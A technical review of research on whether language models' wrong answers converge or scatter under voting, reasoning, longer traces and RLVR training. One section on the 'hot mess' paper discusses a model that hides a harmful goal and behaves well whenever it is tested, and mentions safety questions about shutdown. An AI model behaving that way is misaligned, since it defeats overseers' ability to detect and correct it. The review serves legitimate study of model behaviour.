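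Both results follow from the fact that a vote selects the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time. A single sample has a 30% chance of being right, while a vote over 64 samples has almost no chance. If the right option instead leads with 45%, the vote raises its chance to nearly 100%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy moderately on many questions and raises it a lot on a few. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 47 points on the worst-affected question and rose by 66 on the most improved one.

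Agreement among samples was a poor guide to which questions would suffer. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, whose overall accuracy was close to random guessing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-4.1, a stronger model that also lacks reasoning training. When at least 80% of its 50 samples on a GPQA Diamond question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

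Reasoning training is therefore not necessary for a model to repeat a wrong answer. A written chain of thought can also make agreement a better guide to accuracy. Ding compared GPT-4.1 mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. When agreement was high, the majority answer was wrong 28% of the time with the instruction and 39% without it, though average agreement was almost the same. This doesn't contradict Althoubi's results, because the chains came from a prompt rather than from reasoning training.

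Bahuguna tried to repeat the voting experiment on three reasoning models through commercial services and couldn't. One was unavailable, one often ran out of tokens before answering, and one gave no answers within 4,096 tokens. Althoubi's figures are the closest substitute. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half its samples right on 47.0% of questions with reasoning off and on 33.9% with it on. This suggests voting would hurt a reasoning model on fewer questions, though some of those questions had no right samples, so voting couldn't lower accuracy on them.

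One report that voting harmed a stronger model is hard to trust. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) reported that voting lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 78% to 74.3%. Even 78% is implausibly low for that model on grade-school mathematics. Mehta capped responses at 1,024 tokens and used the last number in the text when no marked answer was found, so some of the recorded answers may have come from unfinished working.

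On harder mathematics, when the vote is wrong, the model often gives scattered answers rather than repeating one error. In Ma and Zhang's experiment on competition problems, the vote among 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could have gained only about nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, usually no five of eight further traces from the same model agreed on an answer. This fits the low collision index that Althoubi found on AIME, where only about a fifth to a quarter of pairs of wrong answers matched even with reasoning on.

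Some methods can do more than count votes. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read several candidate solutions and write a final one, which could recover a right answer that only a minority of samples reached. In Ma and Zhang's tests, the model wrote programs that were then run, and their answer could replace the majority answer only if at least six of eight programs agreed. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

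### Other explanations for the rise

Because Althoubi compared each Qwen3 model with itself, with reasoning on and off, differences in size, training data or model family cannot explain the rise in the collision index. Missing answers cannot explain it either, since the two modes gave usable answers at rates within two percentage points of each other. Ding showed that part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from models favouring options in certain positions. But in Althoubi's comparison, the weights and the order of the options were the same in both modes, and the index also rose on mathematics questions that had no options.

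Faulty answer keys are harder to exclude. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons its way to the truth will give the same "wrong" answer every time, and its collision index will be 1. Matching doesn't help, because both modes count as wrong on such a question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for bad keys by finding questions on which the stronger of 114 models were more likely to reject the official answer. A panel of strong models judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions across seven benchmarks. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One referred to a figure that wasn't in the dataset, and another had a typing error in its official answer.

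Wrong answer keys in GPQA Diamond probably contributed something to the rise, but they are unlikely to have caused most of it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored about 90% on the benchmark, so if it didn't reproduce any wrong keys, at most about 20 of the 198 can be wrong. If all 20 were among the 77 matched questions for Qwen3-32B, and reasoning made the model unanimous on every one, they would account for about 0.09 of the rise of 0.097. That worst case is unlikely. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) found only two GPQA Diamond questions on which all seven of its model runs agreed on an answer other than the official one. Three suspicious questions were checked by hand, and independent evidence suggested a wrong key for one of them.

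Another weakness is that each comparison on the matched mathematics questions uses only 12 to 28 questions. Only three of the nine matched comparisons have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and all three are on multiple-choice tests. The evidence is that every comparison shows a difference in the same direction, and a larger study could find a noticeably smaller effect.

Both models in the same-weights comparison also belong to one family, Qwen3. Althoubi added two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which don't. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models had a higher index than all four without reasoning, and a threshold of 0.45 that Althoubi had set in advance separated the two groups. On the multiple-choice tests, much of the difference comes from Qwen3. Without it, an Olmo model had the higher index in only two of the four Olmo-Gemma pairings on both GPQA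 Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Olmo and Gemma differ in much more than reasoning, so this doesn't refute the effect, but the claim about reasoning models in general depends heavily on Qwen3.

### Corrected slips or a stronger preference

The most serious rival explanation is that reasoning may remove careless slips, which vary from sample to sample, but leave a tempting mistake that recurs on the same question. The remaining wrong answers would then agree more often, even though the model is no more likely to make the tempting mistake than before. Matching by question can't rule this out, because the mix of errors within each question can still change.

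In a constructed example, a model starts with eight answers. One is right, three share a tempting mistake, and four are wrong in different ways.

| | Right | Tempting mistake | Different slips | Collision index | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.14 | Wrong |
| Reasoning corrects the slips | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Reasoning entrenches the mistake | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |

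The index is 1 in both of the last two rows, although reasoning helped in one and hurt in the other. Telling the rows apart requires knowing how often the mistake occurs among all samples, not just among the wrong ones.

On average, the leading wrong option's share of all samples seems to have fallen. Qwen3-8B failed on about 50% of its GPQA Diamond samples with reasoning off and 37% with it on. If the leading wrong option made up 77% of the errors before and 87% after, as in the two-option illustration, its share of all samples fell from about 39% to about 32%. This is a rough estimate, and the average can hide questions on which the mistake became more common. Still, it suggests that much of the measured concentration comes from reasoning removing other errors.

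*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) offers some support for this reading, though the improvement it describes came from model size rather than reasoning. As Qwen2.5 and Llama models got larger, their scattered errors on science questions became much rarer, while errors they repeated in every sample stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes, even when their number did not rise.

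Althoubi's own data, however, suggest that higher accuracy is not enough to concentrate errors. Without reasoning, the larger, more accurate Qwen3 model had a lower collision index than the smaller one on all five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the 32B model without reasoning was nearly as accurate as the 8B model with it (81.1% against 83.3%), but its index was 0.590, against 0.748 for the 8B model. So reasoning seems to affect errors in a way that greater size does not, although the two models did not get the same questions wrong. Longer reasoning may be especially good at removing slips, or it may also draw samples towards one mistake, and the collision index can't distinguish between these explanations.

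Whatever the cause, the shared errors seem to reflect stable preferences for particular wrong answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate how strongly it favoured each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in the remaining runs. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, though those samples came from a different procedure. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which according to Bahuguna tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, varied the input without changing its meaning. Of the models' consistent errors, 77.7% were the same wrong answer in every version.

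The model may not have had a stable preference before it began reasoning. It might spread its first guesses over three wrong options and then, after reasoning, settle on a fourth. The index would rise as if the model had kept its first guess, but reasoning would have created the error rather than entrenched it. Althoubi measured agreement separately in each mode and didn't report whether the most common wrong answer was the same in both. The paper's supplementary records include the graded answer for every sample, so anyone can make this comparison without running the models again.

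## When longer reasoning scatters answers instead

Switching reasoning on made Qwen3's wrong answers agree more often. In two other sets of experiments, however, a given model's answers varied more when its reasoning traces were long. Hägele and colleagues ran the larger set to find out whether capable AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, like a "hot mess".

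### How much of the error is inconsistency

To split error into bias and variance on a multiple-choice question, one can write each answer as a list of numbers. Let y be the correct list, with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Let f be the model's answer on one run, written the same way, and f̄ the average of f over many runs. Then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences and E averages over runs. The left side is the error, known as the Brier score. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For a set of questions,

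error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model gives the same answer to a question every time, so all its errors are consistent. A value near 1 means the average answer is almost correct and nearly all the error comes from variation between runs. The paper's main results use a related formula based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, but the squared-error version showed the same pattern.

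Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family with thinking on. For GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, collecting three answers for each of ten sets. The variance on these tests therefore comes from both the change in examples and random sampling.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning traces. On GPQA, this relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of different sizes, although the larger ones got more questions right. Accuracy also fell as traces got longer, so harder questions may explain part of the rise in error-incoherence.

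The researchers found a similar pattern on SWE-bench, in which a model acts as an agent to fix reported bugs in real software. They ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which of the software's automated tests passed. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took, most steeply for o3-mini.

The measure has a narrower meaning here than on multiple-choice questions. If a test passes in a share s of runs, its error is 1 − s and its variance is s(1 − s), so its error-incoherence is s. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another. It detects intermittent failure but can't show whether two failed attempts contained the same mistake.

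The safety questions covered situations such as the model being shut down or having its goals changed. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers from sample to sample, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance. They also posed the questions without answer options, converted the models' free-form answers into vectors representing their meaning, and measured how far apart the vectors were. The answers were generally more spread out when the reasoning was longer. The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence because they were noisier and the paper plots only the question sets with noticeable trends.

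### Long and short traces on the same question

Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting each GPQA question's samples at the median trace length and each SWE-bench task's runs at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both benchmarks, while average accuracy was about the same in both halves.

This is the best evidence against a simple version of the entrenchment claim, in which a model keeps adding support for its first answer throughout its reasoning. Such a model's answers should vary no more across long traces than across short ones.

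Still, the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency. Traces often run long because a model's first guess conflicts with its working, so the model may already have been undecided in the runs that produced long traces. Raising the reasoning budget is a better test of cause because the experimenter sets the budget. On GPQA, higher budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short traces.

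Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more room to backtrack and correct errors, but developers don't publish how their budget settings work. The researchers looked for signs of correction in Qwen3's traces by measuring how often "Wait" appeared relative to trace length. On GPQA, this frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, errors were more inconsistent when "Wait" was more frequent, which could reflect excessive checking.

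A LessWrong post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, offers another explanation for the difference between long and short traces. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can do so for more. The scatter would then come from the questions and would appear in any model that answered them. This explanation doesn't support the simple entrenchment claim, because the answers would still scatter. The budget results count somewhat against the explanation, because if long arguments inherently made more options look plausible, higher budgets should have increased the scatter too.

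### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Ghosal and colleagues did control the length, by repeatedly inserting "Wait". The result described earlier, in which accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% and then fell to 70.3%, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering GSM8K questions. The researchers also measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as probability spreads over more answers.

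| Test | Average reasoning tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, normal stopping point | 385 | 0.23 |
| GSM8K, forced | 6,136 | 2.79 |
| MATH-500, normal stopping point | 2,657 | 0.02 |
| MATH-500, forced | 4,983 | 0.12 |
| MATH-500, forced further | 16,109 | 3.0 |

On MATH-500, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points as entropy went from 0.02 to 0.12, then fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model reached when it stopped by itself.

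In one of the paper's examples, the model must calculate the profit from renovating and selling a house. It correctly answered $70,000 when it stopped normally and again after 5,000 tokens of reasoning, but after 12,000 tokens it answered −$10,000. This is the reverse of entrenchment, since the model abandoned a correct answer.

Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after the same trace, so their entropy figures measure how undecided the model was at the end of one line of reasoning. Althoubi and Hägele and colleagues compared answers from separate traces. The largest entropy values also look too high to describe the answers alone. If 78.3% of answers were right, an entropy of 3.0 would mean that the wrong ones were spread over more than a thousand different values on at least some questions, whether the paper measured entropy in bits or nats. The figure may therefore also reflect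 differences in how the model worded its response. The steep rise in entropy is still evidence that the model became less settled, but its size is hard to interpret.

To explain why accuracy rose before it fell, Ghosal and colleagues treat an answer as a number drawn from a bell curve with mean μ_π and variance σ_π². The reward follows another bell curve, centred on the best answer μ_r with variance σ_r². The expected reward is then

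E[r] = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) · exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / 2(σ_r² + σ_π²))

(The π under the square root is the number 3.14…, and the subscript π stands for the model.) When the model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong value, spreading them out puts some near the right one, which raises the exponential term. With too much spread, most answers are far from the right value, and the first factor lowers the reward.

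Setting the derivative to zero shows that expected reward is highest at a variance of (μ_r − μ_π)² − σ_r². For example, if the two means are 3 apart and σ_r is 1, the best variance is 8. The expected reward is 0.030 at a variance of 1, 0.081 at 8 and 0.038 at 99. If the means are no more than σ_r apart, any increase in variance lowers the expected reward.

The formula reproduces the rise and fall in accuracy even though the model's average answer never moves closer to the truth. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion. But their experiments don't test the assumption that the average stays fixed. The formula also fits mathematics poorly, because a close answer is still wrong, and random variation is unlikely to hit the right number unless the model has already reached it in some of its working. A majority vote would help settle whether the early gains are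 real. In the bell-curve account, the most likely answer stays the same as the spread grows, so if the vote became more accurate after the first "Wait", the extra reasoning would have improved the model's most likely answer.

The results also come from three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Repeatedly inserting "Wait" is an artificial way to lengthen reasoning, and a model may treat the word as a hint that its answer is wrong. The experiments show that forcing such models to reason far past their stopping point can undo a settled answer, but a current model given a larger reasoning budget may not abandon its answers in the same way.

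### How errors can agree more while variance takes a larger share

The collision index looks only at wrong answers, while error-incoherence also counts a switch between right and wrong as inconsistency. Both can therefore rise together. Suppose a model answers a question ten times with reasoning off and ten times with it on:

| Ten samples | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Collision index |
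|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off: wrong answer A five times, wrong answer B five times | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| On: right five times, wrong answer A five times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With reasoning on, all the wrong answers match, so the collision index rises to 1. Error-incoherence also doubles, even though the variance stays the same. Half the answers are now right, which lowers the squared bias, so variance makes up a larger share of a smaller error.

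For a single question the two measures have an exact relation. If p is the share of right answers and κ is the long-run probability that two wrong answers match, the error is 2(1 − p) and the squared bias is (1 − p)²(1 + κ). So

error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + κ)/2

In the first row κ is 0.5. The index calculated from ten samples is a little lower because it never pairs a sample with itself. At a given accuracy, more agreement among wrong answers lowers error-incoherence, but error-incoherence still goes up if accuracy rises enough at the same time.

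Althoubi's averages for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond show how this could happen. With reasoning on, the error rate fell from about 50% to 37% and the collision index rose from 0.65 to 0.77. For a single question with those values, error-incoherence would rise from 0.59 to 0.67. The actual benchmark figure could differ because it depends on how the errors are distributed across questions, but the two studies' definitions don't make their results incompatible.

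Average accuracy was about equal on long and short traces, so higher accuracy can't explain the difference between them in the same way. Either the wrong answers were more scattered on longer traces, or more of the errors fell on questions that the model sometimes got right. In both cases, the model was less committed to a particular wrong answer. Only the second explanation can apply to a safety question with two options, because all its wrong answers are the same. On such a question, κ is always 1 and error-incoherence is the share of right answers.

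The results can also differ because the studies varied different things. Althoubi makes this point about the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, and it applies to the results of Hägele and colleagues as well:

| Change | Study | Accuracy | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | Althoubi | Rose | Wrong answers agreed more |
| Reasoning budget raised | Hägele and colleagues | Rose | Variance became a slightly smaller share of error in most models |
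| Longer traces compared with shorter ones on the same question | Hägele and colleagues | About the same | Variance was a much larger share of error |
| Model forced past its stopping point | Ghosal and colleagues | Rose, then fell | Entropy rose, steeply at the end |

A model can thus settle on fewer wrong answers when reasoning is turned on, but its answers can scatter if it is made to reason for too long. The small models' answers were already highly concentrated at the normal stopping point.

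In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), switching on reasoning did not make models' answers more consistent. The study tested models on geographic questions about cities, giving each model the same background information and repeating each run with ten random seeds. The smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning on was the second least stable configuration tested. On questions about Hanoi that contained a trap, Qwen3-14B with reasoning on rejected the trap outright in two runs and fell for it completely in another.

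More effort made little difference in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), which asked models from two providers to recommend products. The researchers repeated the same request and measured how much the lists of products overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. From low to high effort, the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for one model and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for the other, and the researchers attribute even less than that to effort. Both studies measured the consistency of all responses, so neither contradicts the finding that wrong answers to exam questions agree more. But a request for a recommendation has no single correct answer, and the greater agreement may be limited to questions that have one.

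### Averaging answers and reasoning in parallel

If a model's errors are scattered, combining several answers should help. In their averaging experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the error after averaging n answers was

error(n) = bias² + variance / n

In the worked example, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.5 to about 0.016 in both rows. The error would fall from 2 to about 1.52 with reasoning off and from 1 to about 0.52 with it on, and almost all of the remaining error would be bias. Hägele and colleagues also point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message usually can't go back and try again.

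Ghosal and colleagues propose "parallel thinking", a majority vote over several separate traces, as a better use of a fixed number of tokens. On GSM8K, their smallest model normally used 385 tokens, so a budget of 16,000 tokens would cover about 40 normal traces. Parallel thinking raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, while using the same budget for one trace extended with repeated "Wait" insertions lowered it by 11.8 points.

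In this comparison, parallel thinking does much better than forced continuation, which is a poor use of 16,000 tokens. The result is weaker evidence about models trained to use large token budgets, because those models can gain accuracy from a single longer trace. Like any majority vote, parallel thinking works best on scattered errors, like those Hägele and colleagues found on long traces, and worst on the repeated errors that remain when reasoning is on.

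### The dispute over misalignment

Hägele and colleagues conclude from their results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They argue that this makes it relatively more important to prevent developers from training models on the wrong goals, since a model may pursue those goals consistently.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper shifted between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a powerful model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance would count as highly incoherent, though it might still pursue goals that conflict with human interests. RobertM concluded that the experiments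 didn't justify predictions about superintelligent systems.

RobertM also disputed the claims about model size. The paper reports that inconsistent errors made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' errors on easy MMLU questions, while on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with size, a trend it describes as noisy. RobertM noted that for Gemma 3 the share fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The paper's claims had clearer support from an artificial task, in which very small models, with at most about 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. RobertM replied that their bias came from a lack of ability, so it was no evidence about whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

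Two of the paper's authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across samples. The other apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the paper. This author argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but don't specifically try to control how much of it is bias and how much is variance, so measuring the split is a reasonable way to predict what the remaining failures will look like. The revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

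They also disagreed about a model that deliberately hides a harmful goal. RobertM argued that such a model could look friendly and "incoherent" during testing. The second author replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the tests provoke the harmful behaviour, because the goal adds no measured bias if the model behaves well whenever it is tested. Error-incoherence is also a share of the total error over many questions, so scattered mistakes on most of them could hide a consistent and dangerous failure on one.

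Another commenter thought the link with task difficulty was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes count as variance. But a model can make the same mistake every time, which adds to bias. Lower accuracy alone reduces error-incoherence under the formula for a single question, so the rise on harder questions was not inevitable.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that inconsistency has several causes that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency on long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent decides. If the failure then disappears, the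 agent had lost track of the instruction. The post reports no results from this test, and Hägele and colleagues did not investigate why errors become less consistent as traces get longer.

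## Where a model's preferred wrong answer comes from and whether other models share it

A model that gives the same wrong answer across many samples may have learned that preference from its initial training text, from later training in reasoning, or from both. Developers teach reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. It isn't obvious how RLVR could help a wrong answer persist.

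### What training on checked answers reinforces

In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to one question, often eight. The checker gives each right response a reward r of 1 and each wrong one 0. The algorithm then compares each response with its group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one response in eight is right, its A is about +2.65 and each wrong response has an A of about −0.38.

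The algorithm can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time and by a rarer, equally valid one 5% of the time. The familiar method appears in 94% of groups of eight answers and the rarer one in 34%, so the familiar method is reinforced more often and becomes still more frequent in later groups. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle that concentrates probability on a shrinking set of correct solutions in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

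A common mistake should become less common under the same rule, because the algorithm penalises it whenever the group includes a right response. But if all eight responses are wrong, they all have the same reward, A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If a model is right 1% of the time, all eight responses will be wrong on 92% of attempts. The mistakes most likely to survive RLVR are therefore those the model already makes almost every time.

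### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a more general account of how training can amplify existing preferences. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of:

π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x; π_base)

Here π_base is the original model, π̂ the sharpened one, and r_self a score that the original model gives to response y. The simplest score is the logarithm of the response's own probability. Training on that score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, leads to

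π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and a sharper result. Sharpening adds no information, but it can raise accuracy if a model's likeliest responses tend to be its best. In the paper's experiments, picking the likeliest of 50 responses often beat the usual method of choosing the likeliest token at each step.

Sharpening can also turn a wrong answer into the model's favourite, because it acts on whole responses and many responses can end in the same answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by two traces with probability 0.3 each and a wrong answer by one trace with probability 0.4. The right answer leads by 60% to 40%. With β = 1/3, the formula raises each trace's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, and the wrong answer then leads by 61% to 39%.

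RLVR isn't sharpening in this strict sense, because its reward comes from outside the model. But it resembles sharpening in that, among the responses that pass the check, the likelier ones gain the most probability. Researchers dispute whether this effect accounts for most of what RLVR does.

### New abilities or narrower sampling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

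pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Training raises the model's probability of solving the first problem from 0.10 to 0.60 and lowers its probability of solving the second from 0.02 to 0.

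| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 6% | 99.7% |
| After | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training moved more problems close to 100% accuracy but also left more at exactly zero. The base models gave fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, which suggests that training had mostly selected among existing ways of reasoning. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes. When the researchers read the base model's working on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

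Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds no ability. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, though it can make the model's responses less varied. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more went from solved to unsolved.

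They also trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, and pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A wrong response lost a point rather than scoring zero, so a group with no right answers could still change the model, presumably by making the sampled mistakes less likely. The narrowing therefore looks more like a product of the training recipe than a necessary result of RLVR.

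*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against pure sharpening. It compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt, with a version trained with GRPO, which solved 19.3%. Sampling from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power did no better on AIME than always taking the likeliest token. The researchers then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

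So training changed a small number of the base model's decisions, and sharpening the base model's probabilities didn't reproduce those changes. However, the sharpening method worked poorly on long responses. The share of responses that never reached an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a better method might have recovered more. The hybrid model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model, which again suggests that the accuracy gain doesn't require losing as much variety as full training does.

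The starting point for training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not first been trained on worked solutions, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the question as still open. It finds that hard problems do the most to extend what a model can solve, although they add little to its average score during training.

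Most of this evidence concerns right answers. Pass@k shows whether a right answer appears among the attempts, but a model that fails all 256 attempts could be giving 256 different wrong answers or the same one every time. RLVR may therefore remove rare right answers without making the wrong answers any more alike. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, training changes the distribution of a model's outputs but not how the model represents reasoning errors internally. If that holds beyond arithmetic, a model's tendency to make a given error probably predates RLVR.

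### Lost variety at branch points

A model's traces can become more alike only in wording, which would matter little, or in the ideas they use. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports both kinds of convergence among responses to the same prompt. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the two more carefully. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from many models and had a language model merge the steps that made the same mathematical point. This produced a tree for each problem, with a branch wherever solutions took different next steps.

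At each branch, they calculated how strongly a model preferred one continuation over another. Models trained with RLVR had stronger preferences than distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's traces. This gap appeared when the continuations made different mathematical points, and in three of four model pairs it was larger than when the continuations worded the same point differently.

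The researchers then sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 branch points. The RLVR versions of both models produced less varied next steps than the distilled versions, though the difference was modest for Qwen3-8B. It produced on average 2.3 fewer distinct next steps after RLVR than after distillation, and the share of the most common step was 3 percentage points higher. Gemma 3 12B produced 8.0 fewer, and the share of its most common step was 7 points higher.

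Mazes made it easier to tell useful variety from error. With no restrictions, an RLVR-trained Qwen3-8B solved 13.0% of 500 mazes and the distilled version solved 7.6%. When the software blocked moves into walls, the RLVR-trained model solved 39.2% and the distilled model 62.6%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid illegal moves, but once the software prevented those moves, the distilled model's greater variety helped it solve more mazes.

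Although the RLVR models considered fewer routes, they were better at recovering from a wrong one. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back at dead ends in the mazes from 0.7% to 15.4%. When Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step into a mathematics solution, the RLVR models reached the right answer 4 to 29 percentage points more often than their distilled counterparts.

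Althoubi cites this loss of variety as a possible cause of the agreement among wrong answers. The link is indirect because Saha and colleagues built their trees only from correct solutions, and they compared RLVR with distillation rather than reasoning with no reasoning. Qwen3 also uses the same weights in both modes, so for training to explain why wrong answers agree more with thinking on, it must have affected the thinking mode more.

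### Training a model on its own majority answer

Reinforcement can favour a wrong answer directly when there is no answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If p is the current share of the majority answer, a complete update would move it to

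p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three such updates. Real training steps produce smaller increases, but He and colleagues prove that the share converges on 100% as long as the same answer stays in the majority, whether or not that answer is right.

They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident responses. On 22 problems, the model only became surer of its initial answer. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. This is almost entirely entrenchment, though it comes from training rather than from a longer reasoning trace.

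Chance can decide which answer wins when two start out close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers with a single token. Early in training, a few lucky groups can put the second most likely answer ahead, after which the reward widens its lead. In one simulated case with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In sets of questions that the researchers kept training, none of the 1,792 that had settled on an answer later changed. The probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

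P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable, g the initial gap between the two answers' scores, η the effective step size, and σ the accumulated noise of the votes. In a real network, updates to the less popular answers also shift the gap, so the full formula adds a correction. A settled wrong answer may therefore owe something to one training run's luck, and a second run from the same starting model could settle on a different answer.

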